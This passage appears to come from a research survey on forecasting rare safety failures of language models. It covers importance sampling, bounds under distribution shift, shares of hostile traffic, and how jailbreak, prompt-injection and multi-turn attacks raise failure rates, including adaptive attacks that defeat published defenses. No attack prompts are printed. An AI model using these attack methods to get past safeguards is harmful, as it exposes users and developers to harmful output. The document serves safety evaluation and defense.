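Forecasts can be far too low when a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and 0.32% are attacks that a program optimized against the model. A random sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimized attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. So the ten highest evaluation scores usually come from the milder prompts, and even if they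 lie on a perfect line, a forecast based on that line doesn't account for the optimized attacks.

More elaborate curve-fitting can't solve this problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about 3. Both results come from small models, and the training requires a large set of prompts that includes rare ones.

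### Estimating small failure rates with fewer answers

The straight-line method also needs good estimates of f(x), which are expensive when f(x) is small. If a prompt fails 0.01% of the time, a developer who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique that draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then corrects for the change:

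1. Make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less often.
2. Sample k answers to the prompt from the unsafe version and have a judge label each one harmful or harmless.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

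Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is (250/5,000)/500, or 0.01%.

The unsafe version must be able to give every harmful answer the original can give, or the estimate will miss some. It must also stay fairly similar to the original, or a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version begin an answer and the original finish it. They use a tenth of the requests to search for the best settings.

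The estimates agreed with ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, some estimates are far too small to check by ordinary sampling. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about five in a trillion, and the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models normally lack. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

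Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst case on new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one in 1,000 evaluation prompts makes the model fail more than 10% of the time, a deployment of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

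Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 reworded requests. A random 30% served as the evaluation set and the other 70% stood in for deployment, and the predictions closely matched the results. The random split made this a favorable test, because nearly every request would have had rewordings in both sets. The formula also uses only the failure rates observed in the evaluation, so if no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, it predicts that no future prompt will. Forecasting beyond the highest observed rate still requires an extrapolation such as the straight line, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

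Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem. They used three tiny models that always chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often a random prompt would make each model choose one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs of each model on each type of prompt, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Searching for prompts that produced the token gave better estimates than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating.

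A search for prompts that trigger a rare failure can fail completely if it finds none. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that for the rarest tokens, the search methods often return an estimate of exactly zero, while the leading extrapolation method tends to overestimate. They argue that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, even if another is more accurate on average.

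### If the prompts come from a different source

The zero-failure bound and both forecasting studies assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. Their queries try to get harmful information, but a model wrote them without seeing any replies, so it could not learn from its failures. The forecasts apply to more queries of the same kind, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers for future work.

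Without this assumption, the 3/m limit no longer applies. Even if three million tests on prompts drawn from P find no failures, a type of prompt that makes up less than about a millionth of traffic could still fail every time, and an attacker could send only prompts of that type. The tests also provide no evidence about prompts that have zero probability under P.

The straight line has a similar weakness, because a new source of prompts can have a different tail. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in their password game by drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose about 4.5-fold. The size of the deployment, n, is also a poor measure of exposure when attackers adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need only a few hundred attempts to find a prompt that wouldn't turn up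 in billions of random draws.

Individual failure rates remain valid, because f(x) depends on the model and the prompt, not on who sends it. A high forecast of worst-query risk also remains a warning, since an attacker could send ordinary prompts until one worked, and will probably find more effective ones. A low forecast does not show that the model is safe from attack, because it covers only the prompts that P is likely to produce.

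The forecasts can remain useful for accidental harm in ordinary traffic as long as developers keep the evaluation prompts up to date. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest f(x) in live traffic after release and refitting the line as new prompts arrive. This could give a developer some warning as users' habits change. It would help less against an attacker whose first successful prompt looks nothing like the earlier traffic.

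## How fast does a guarantee weaken when the prompts change?

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic also puts an upper limit on the failure rate on other traffic, if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. How much the guarantee weakens depends on how far the prompts shift and how the developer measures that shift.

Let A be the set of prompts on which the model always fails, and suppose for simplicity that it never fails on any other prompt. Its average failure rate over the deployment distribution P is then P(A), the probability that a random prompt from P belongs to A. Call this rate ε and suppose it is one in a million, which takes about three million tests without a failure to certify. When users switch to another distribution Q, the failure rate becomes Q(A). The developer doesn't know Q, but may be willing to assume that it lies within a certain radius of P. The developer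 can then guarantee only that the failure rate is no higher than the largest value Q(A) can take within that radius.

### Four measures of distance

The simplest assumption is a cap on the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x). If no prompt becomes more than Λ (capital lambda) times as common as before, then Q(x) ≤ ΛP(x) for every prompt in A, and adding these up gives

Q(A) ≤ Λε

With a density ratio of at most 10, the failure rate can rise to one in 100,000.

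Total variation distance is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all prompts. It equals the largest difference between the two distributions on any set of prompts. If it is at most ρ (rho), the probability of A can therefore rise by at most ρ:

Q(A) ≤ ε + ρ

With a total variation of 0.01, the failure rate can reach about 1%, which is 10,000 times its old value. This happens if 1% of traffic moves from harmless prompts to prompts in A.

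The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x), so a given change counts for more when the prompt was rare under P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over prompts drawn from Q, measured in nats. For both divergences, an argument in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) reduces the problem to two outcomes, failure and no failure. For any Q, we can rearrange the probability within the failure set A so that Q(x)/P(x) is the same for every prompt there, then do the same outside A. This doesn't change Q(A), and it can't increase the divergence from P, because evening out the ratios can't increase the average of a convex function. Finding the worst case therefore only requires comparing the old failure probability, ε, with the new one, q.

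For two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is (q − ε)²/ε + (q − ε)²/(1 − ε), which simplifies to (q − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)). Requiring this to be at most ρ and solving for q gives

Q(A) ≤ ε + √(ρε(1 − ε))

A chi-squared divergence of 1 allows a failure rate of about 0.1%. De Bock (2026) derives the corresponding formula for the smallest possible average in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*. Aigner-Horev and colleagues define the divergence as half of De Bock's, so a radius of 1 on their scale allows about 0.14%. Anyone who states a chi-squared radius therefore needs to specify the definition.

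The KL bound is the largest q that satisfies

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ ρ

This equation has no simple solution, but a computer can find q quickly. For a KL divergence of 1 nat, q is about 9.5%. Prompts in A have then become about 95,000 times as common, but the logarithm of that factor is only about 11.5. Multiplied by the 9.5% of traffic that these prompts now make up, it adds about 1.09 nats to the divergence. All other prompts have become slightly less common, which subtracts about 0.09 nats.

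If a model fails on one in a million ordinary prompts, a KL ambiguity set with a radius of about 13.8 nats includes a distribution on which it always fails. Suppose P is the distribution of ordinary prompts, A is the set of prompts on which the model fails, and ε is the probability of A under P. Removing every prompt outside A gives a distribution Q in which each remaining prompt is 1/ε times as common as before. The log ratio ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is then ln(1/ε) for each of these prompts, so its average under Q, which is the KL divergence, is also ln(1/ε). When ε is one in a million, this is about 13.8.

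| Measure | Radius | Highest Q(A) if ε is one in a million | Highest Q(A) if ε is one in a billion | Distance from P to P restricted to A, if ε is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 0.999999 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 999,999 |
| KL | 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 13.8 nats |

The table shows how much each bound improves when a developer makes the model a thousand times safer on ordinary traffic. The density-ratio bound improves a thousandfold and the chi-squared bound about 32-fold, but the KL bound only falls from 9.5% to 5.9%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the worst case at a fixed KL radius shrinks extremely slowly when ε is very small, roughly like ρ/ln(1/ε). The table doesn't show that a density-ratio limit is safer than a KL limit, because the four radii are not equivalent.

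The developer can also start from a target, such as keeping Q(A) below 0.1%, and work out how small ε must be. For a density ratio of up to 10, an ε below 0.01% is enough, which takes about 30,000 clean tests. For a chi-squared divergence of 1, ε has to be about one in a million, which takes three million clean tests. For a KL divergence of 1 nat, ε would have to be around 10⁻⁴³⁸, which no amount of testing could establish. For a total variation of 0.01, no value of ε is small enough, because Q(A) could reach 1% even if ε were zero.

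Most real prompts fail some of the time instead of always or never. De Bock's general formula covers this case for chi-squared. For a moderate radius ρ, its mirror image gives a worst-case average equal to the mean of f(x) over P plus √ρ times the standard deviation. In the invented example with five groups of prompts, the mean is 0.076% and the standard deviation is about 1.28%, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 could raise the average to 1.35%. If the same 0.076% came from prompts that always fail, the average could rise to 2.8%, so the simplified model is more pessimistic.

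These formulas don't determine which radius the developer should assume. Williams and colleagues measured effects of natural drift of at most about 2.5-fold, but this doesn't show that a density ratio of 10 is large enough. A 2.5-fold rise in a failure rate proves only that some prompts became at least 2.5 times as common. It doesn't limit how much more common any particular prompt became, and the rarest prompts are the hardest to track.

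### Prompts outside the support

The density-ratio, chi-squared and KL measures all divide by P(x), so they are infinite if Q gives any probability to a prompt where P(x) is zero. Such a Q falls outside the ambiguity set at any finite radius. All three bounds therefore put Q(A) at zero when P(A) is zero. This is correct for every Q in the set, but, like the ordinary average, it provides no evidence about unseen prompts.

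Total variation subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them, so a radius of 0.01 includes distributions in which 1% of traffic consists of prompts that nobody has sent before. The bound ε + ρ allows for the model failing on all of them, so it can never fall below ρ, however well the model does on ordinary traffic.

The guarantee hardly helps against a user who chooses one prompt and sends it repeatedly, even if every prompt has some chance of appearing in ordinary use. Suppose the prompt is 100 tokens long and, in ordinary use, each token has about a one in 20 chance of following the ones before it. The whole prompt then has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. The user sends it with probability 1, so the density ratio is about 10¹³⁰ and the KL divergence is about 300 nats, more than 20 times the radius at which failure can already be certain. The total variation is almost exactly 1, its maximum.

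A user who keeps sending the same 100-token question about pasta is just as far from P. These distances measure how unusual a distribution is, and any single person's prompts are very unusual compared with everyone's combined. A radius wide enough to cover individual users is therefore too wide to give a useful limit, even if none of them is hostile.

KL and similar measures also ignore whether two prompts resemble each other. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the problem with photographs. They compare the distribution of gray levels in an image that has lost some contrast with the distributions in the true image and in a version too dark to show much detail. The true image has a higher KL divergence from the faded one than the dark image does (5.05 against 2.33), so any set of distributions within a given KL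 divergence of the faded image that includes the true image also includes the dark one.

Gao and Kleywegt prefer the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with longer moves counting for more. By this measure the true image is closer (30.7 against 84.0). Distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original can also include points to which the original gives zero probability. For prompts, however, this distance gives a useful limit only if similar prompts have similar failure rates, and Angell and colleagues' tests of reworded prompts show that they may not.

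### A small share of hostile traffic

Attackers normally share a service with far more ordinary users. Let α (alpha) be the share of prompts that are hostile, and let R be the distribution from which the attackers' prompts come. Traffic as a whole then follows a mixture of P and R, with an average failure rate of

(1 − α)ε + αR(A)

Kuhn and colleagues trace this kind of model to the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in the 1960s to study data in which a small fraction of observations might come from anywhere. The total variation distance between P and the mixture is at most α, so the average failure rate can't exceed ε + α, even if every hostile prompt lies outside the support of P. But this limits only the average over all traffic, and the failure rate on the attackers' prompts, R(A), can still be 100%.

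Suppose a service with 100 million users receives a billion prompts a day, and ε is again one in a million. Two thousand of the users are attackers who each send five hostile prompts a day, so α is one in 100,000. Half of the hostile prompts succeed, independently of one another. The average failure rate is then about 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000006, or 0.0006%. This is far below the 0.1% limit in the earlier invented example, but it still means about 6,000 harmful answers a day, of which about 5,000 go to attackers.

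| What the developer counts | Share with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.0006% |
| Hostile prompts | 50% |
| All users, each day | 0.003% |
| Hostile users, each day | 97% |
| Days with at least one harmful answer | 100% |

All of these percentages describe the same service. A constraint therefore has to specify whether it counts prompts, users or days, and a limit on users must also state which users and over what period. Even the number of harmful answers doesn't show how they are distributed. The 5,000 answers could go to 5,000 people, one each, or to one person who has found a reliable prompt and is collecting material in bulk.

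The average failure rate per prompt can also fall because the company attracts more harmless users. If ordinary traffic doubles and the attackers carry on as before, the rate falls from 6 per million to 3.5 per million, even though the number of harmful answers rises from about 6,000 to 7,000 a day.

A limit on the number of days with any harmful answer is much stricter. For a 95% chance that a billion prompts produce no harmful answers, the average failure rate has to be about one in 20 billion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of prompts, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in predicted failures. This prediction is reliable only if the failure rate was measured on the same mixture of prompts that the service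 will receive. In this example, a developer who multiplied ε by a billion would expect 1,000 harmful answers a day instead of 6,000.

### Reweighting for a known shift

If the developer knows how the prompts will change, there is no need to assume the worst Q within a radius. The average failure rate under Q equals

Σ P(x) w(x) f(x), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

so the developer can reuse tests on prompts from P and give each result the weight w(x). If disguised prompts are about to grow from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, for instance, each test on a disguised prompt counts ten times.

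An early application to language models came from Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*. Their method helps a company choose standing instructions for a model, and part of it deals with a change in users' prompts. It requires scored answers to prompts from the old distribution, but only the prompts themselves from the new one:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and use it to estimate a range for each weight w(x).
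2. Keep each scored example with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the biggest estimated weight. The remaining examples roughly follow the new distribution.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the harm scores of these examples.
4. Raise the limit to allow for errors in the weights.

Zollo and colleagues tested this on a shift from general chatbot prompts to prompts that people had written to elicit harmful answers. They had about 40,000 scored examples of the first kind and 39,000 unscored prompts of the second, and calculated upper limits on the median toxicity score for the new prompts. The limit that ignored the shift was 0.00078, which failed because the measured median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. Reweighting the scored examples to account for the shift gave a limit of 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the measured median. Even when a limit on the median holds,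 nearly half of the answers can be much more toxic.

The method needs more examples when the weights are large. On average, the second step keeps only n/b of the original n examples, so if the biggest weight, b, is 1,000, then 40,000 examples shrink to about 40. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove more generally that when the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much, an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of Q from P. That is about 150 samples when D is 5 nats and 500 million when D is 20.

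Estimating a rare failure can take far more samples than the overall divergence suggests. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace Q with Q restricted to the event of interest. In the worst case at 1 nat, where 9.5% of the new traffic lies in A, Q restricted to A is the same as P restricted to A. Only one in a million prompts drawn from P lies in A, so the relevant divergence is 13.8 nats and the developer needs about a million samples. If P(A) is zero, samples from P include no prompts in A to reweight.

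Later work shows more clearly how unknown weights limit what can be guaranteed. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a question-answering system that must answer at least a given share of new questions and keep its error rate on them below a limit. They prove that if the developer knows nothing about the weights except a maximum density ratio, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements across all such shifts, however much data it has. Certification becomes possible but difficult with extra assumptions about the shift. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued 583 certificates when it had the exact weights and 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method issued no certificates.

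When the developer can label some of the new prompts, recalibrating on them is often simpler than reweighting old ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answers only if its confidence passes a threshold set to keep errors below 10%. Rephrasing the prompts in a formal style left the error rate at 7.8%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 20.3%, and recalibrating the threshold on a few hundred labeled examples lowered it to 6.7%.

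A service can also recalibrate continuously. The method in *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) predicts an upper limit on the risk of each answer and becomes more cautious whenever an answer exceeds its limit. It gives more weight to old examples that resemble the current prompt. Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run share of answers over the limit approaches its target for any sequence of prompts and any choice of weights. In their tests on small models, similarity weights did not consistently improve on using a short window of recent examples.

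The long-run guarantee still allows a cluster of bad answers just after a sudden change, and the system has to find out how risky each answer was before it can adjust. This may be acceptable when the bad answers are wrong answers to trivia questions, but the guarantee is much less useful against an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, or whose prompts the developer can't sample beforehand. Zollo and colleagues remark that truly adversarial distributions are hard to anticipate.

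## How far do real attackers move the prompts, and how much do failures rise?

No published study appears to have measured the divergence between attackers' prompts and the deployment distribution P, using KL, total variation or a similar measure. Researchers have instead collected jailbreaks that people share online, looked for attacks in public chat logs, and compared attacks with ordinary prompts on features such as length. Most of the attacks they found are close to ordinary prompts in style. Failure rates are better measured, and range from well under 1% for old, well-known attacks on recent models to 100% for a crowd competing for prizes.

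### What share of traffic is hostile?

The answer depends on the service and on what counts as hostile. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free, anonymous access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations, containing 2.6 million user messages, and ran two automatic toxicity detectors on the messages. The detectors often disagreed, with 10.46% of user messages flagged by at least one and only 3.73% flagged by both. About 89% of the messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual.

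Toxicity is a poor measure of hostile intent. A user who swears at the chatbot counts as toxic, but one who politely asks for help with a weapon may not. The rate also varies between datasets. OpenAI's detector flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M (another large public chat log) and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which collects conversations that users chose to share.

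Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet. The seven most common appeared 9,845 times, about 0.4% of messages if each appearance is one message. They came from at most 1,297 of the roughly 205,000 IP addresses in the log. The detectors flagged about 52% of the answers to these prompts, compared with 6.6% of all answers. Without these prompts, the overall rate would have been about 6.4%, so they barely changed the average even though their answers were flagged about eight times as often as the rest. The prompt with the most users had the lowest success rate of the seven, 16%, possibly because OpenAI had already adapted its models to it.

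*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) applies a stricter filter to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It keeps only one-message conversations that OpenAI's detector flagged and whose prompts drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. About 16,850 prompts remained, roughly 0.8% of the two million conversations. The filter misses any attack that took several messages.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections, which together contain 2.2 million conversations. The user's side was toxic in about 5% of the conversations, and in a third of those the chatbot's side was toxic too. The paper calls every conversation in that 5% a jailbreak, whether or not it succeeded and whatever the user intended. Two of the collections come from hacking events at the DEF CON security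 conference, so the 5% isn't a share of ordinary traffic.

Many more people have tried a jailbreak at some point than these figures suggest. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Common motives were curiosity, fun and finding information. This definition of jailbreaking is very broad, and it counts someone who tried once in a year the same as someone who tries daily.

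| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly users who have ever tried to get around a refusal | About 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages that at least one detector flagged as toxic | 10.5% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with a toxic user side | 5.0% |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Conversations that yielded an adversarial prompt | About 0.8% |
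| Zhao and colleagues | Messages with one of seven copied jailbreaks | About 0.4% |

None of these figures is an estimate of α, the hostile share of prompts, for a current commercial service, and no such estimate seems to be public. The figures also provide little information about the most dangerous users, who are probably too rare to show up in any of them.

### How different are the prompts?

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled the best-known collection of jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and 1,405 of these were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most belonged to amateurs, and 79% shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

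The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as the other shared prompts. The gap with everyday messages is probably larger, because people tend to share long, reusable prompts. User messages averaged about 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the jailbreaks look about twice as long as WildChat messages and eight times as long as LMSYS-Chat-1M messages, although the token counts aren't exactly comparable.

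Shen and colleagues also used a program that represents texts as points in space, with similar meanings close together. Most jailbreaks were near harmless prompts about games and stories. They warn that this makes jailbreaks hard to detect by meaning alone.

Creo and colleagues compared toxic and normal conversations on measures of length, vocabulary, repetition, readability and predictability. They report Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. Delta is 0 when neither group tends to score higher, and 1 when every member of one group outscores every member of the other. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest delta was 0.20, for the length of successful jailbreaks compared with normal conversations. If we ignore ties, this means a random successful jailbreak is longer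 than a random normal conversation 60% of the time.

The paper concludes that the complexity of real jailbreaks has a practical ceiling. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because the paper selected jailbreaks by toxicity. That method picks up people who write crude sexual messages, and they have no reason to make those messages unusually complex. It would also put a careful attacker whose messages contain nothing offensive in the normal group.

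Attacks can also resemble ordinary prompts in style and still be far from P. A difference on any feature gives only a minimum for the total variation. A delta of 0.20 implies a total variation of at least about 0.11. A good detector would give a much higher minimum. If it flagged 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary prompts, total variation would be at least 0.89, and some prompts would be at least 90 times as common among attackers. But even if the two groups matched on every feature anyone has measured, they could still have no prompts in common, which would make the total variation 1.

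The WildChat figures give a rough estimate of the KL divergence for an attacker who sends only the seven copied prompts, in the proportions found in the log. These prompts make up about one message in 268, so each becomes 268 times as common, and the divergence is ln 268, or about 5.6 nats. For an attacker who sends only the rarest of the seven, it is about 9.2 nats. Even 5.6 nats is too large for a useful guarantee. If a model failed on one in a million ordinary prompts, a KL ambiguity set with that radius would still include a distribution on which it failed about 45% of the time. These attackers are also the easiest to cover, since their prompts were common enough to appear hundreds of times in a public log.

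Attackers could also differ from typical users in the languages they use, but there is little evidence on this. Zhao and colleagues found that 53% of WildChat messages were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. They don't give a separate breakdown for jailbreaks.

Attackers' habits also change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses dated votes from a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate how the mix of attacks shifts. Its simulated novices favor the prompts with the most votes, and its simulated experts favor those gaining votes fastest. This is plausible, but it isn't a record of what attackers chose. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that between July 2025 and July 2026 users were moving past fixed, copied prompts. Bitsight is a security vendor, and its monitoring of forums and private channels can't show how common each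 approach is. If the report is right, though, estimates based on copied prompts are becoming less relevant.

### Fluent attacks and strange strings

Some attacks are written in fluent language, while others contain strings of characters that a program has optimized and that no ordinary user would type. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, separates the two quite well. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as picking one of ten equally likely options. In tests for *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful fluent attacks had average perplexities between 8 and 14, compared with about 2,300 to 4,300 for the optimized strings.

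A filter that blocks prompts with very high perplexity would therefore stop most of the strings and should affect few ordinary users. It would not stop the fluent attacks, which worked at least as well in most of the tests. On three small open models, the fluent methods succeeded on 89% to 97% of 159 harmful requests, compared with 52% to 90% for the strings. People also seem to prefer fluent attacks. In the public challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes, participants most often relied on innocent-looking context in ordinary language. No other approach contributed to at least one success on each of the nine tasks.

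Researchers have also measured distance using a model's internal activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that one kind of optimized attack is well separated from legitimate prompts, which here include plainly worded harmful requests. In this case, the optimization makes the attack stand out, since a harmful request without it looks normal.

The measured distance between attacks and ordinary prompts can depend heavily on which harmless prompts researchers use for comparison. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compares harmful requests with two sets of harmless prompts, using internal signals from Llama-3.1-8B. General chat messages were easy to tell apart from the harmful requests, but harmless prompts on similar subjects, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste, overlapped with them substantially. The harmful requests were direct, with no jailbreak attempts,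 but the same problem would affect any measured distance between attackers and ordinary users. The same attack can be far from the deployment distribution of a general assistant and close to that of a chatbot for hospital staff.

The difference between fluent attacks and optimized strings also matters for testing. A large sample of ordinary traffic might include fluent attacks, which resemble the disguised prompts in the invented example, but it would almost never include optimized strings.

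### From fixed tests to adaptive attackers

Early measurements showed that the best attack can succeed much more often than the average one. Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5, which answered 41% of them even without a jailbreak, partly because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice. With 55 jailbreak prompts from their collection, the average success rate rose to 69%, and the most effective prompt succeeded 99.8% of the time.

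After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. The new version blocked the known prompts much better than slightly altered versions of them, so a developer who retested only the known prompts would have overestimated the improvement.

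*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses. For most of them, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. Those tests used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker see how the system responded and revise the attack, with plenty of computing power. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defenses.

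Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. The attacker then controls only part of the prompt. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks:

| Model | Added defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
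|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comparison of two runs (MELON) | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Marking of trusted text (Spotlighting) | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained against injections | None | 5% | 96% |

In at least half of these rows, a developer who ran only the fixed test would have reported that no attack succeeded. A fixed test measures the failure rate under one distribution Q chosen in advance, while an adaptive attack searches for the Q with the highest failure rate. The search was fairly short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defense.

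Knowing how the defense worked also helped the attack. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has ample resources, because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all. Their results don't show how many real attackers would make the effort.

They also held a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defense that the automated search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

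The success rate per submission was far lower. It was mostly around 1% or less against defended versions of GPT-5 Mini, and the highest rate for any defended model was about 44%. The whole group could still reach 100% because it made so many attempts. If each submission has a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand independent submissions have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Neither figure describes a typical attacker. The contest offered up to $8,000 to the winner and attracted people who enjoy this kind of problem, so the group was more skilled and persistent than the public. The per-submission rate has the opposite bias, because it includes beginners and people who submitted the same thing repeatedly. The rate rose in several cases when the organizers added a defense, and for one model it went from 9.3% to 23.8%. The defense is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, so the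 rate probably depends heavily on who submitted what. For a harm that needs only one success, the result for the whole group is more relevant, provided attackers share what they find.

### One message or a whole conversation

A user who gets a refusal can carry on talking. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with longer conversations for the technology company Cisco. They sent 2,006 one-message attacks to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. Some of the results were:

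| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4's failure rate was nine times as high in multi-turn conversations as on single-turn prompts. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would think GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equally safe, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude in conversations. Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn failure rate.

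The Amazon models failed less often in conversations than on single messages, which is surprising if a conversation gives the attacker every option a single message does and more. The likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and those may have suited the Amazon models' weaknesses. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both the effect of conversation and the change in attacks, so it could be misleading for the other models too.

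The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. An average conversation contained nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher. But Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product, which would block some attacks. They also caution that their prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use.

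### Newer models under the same attacks

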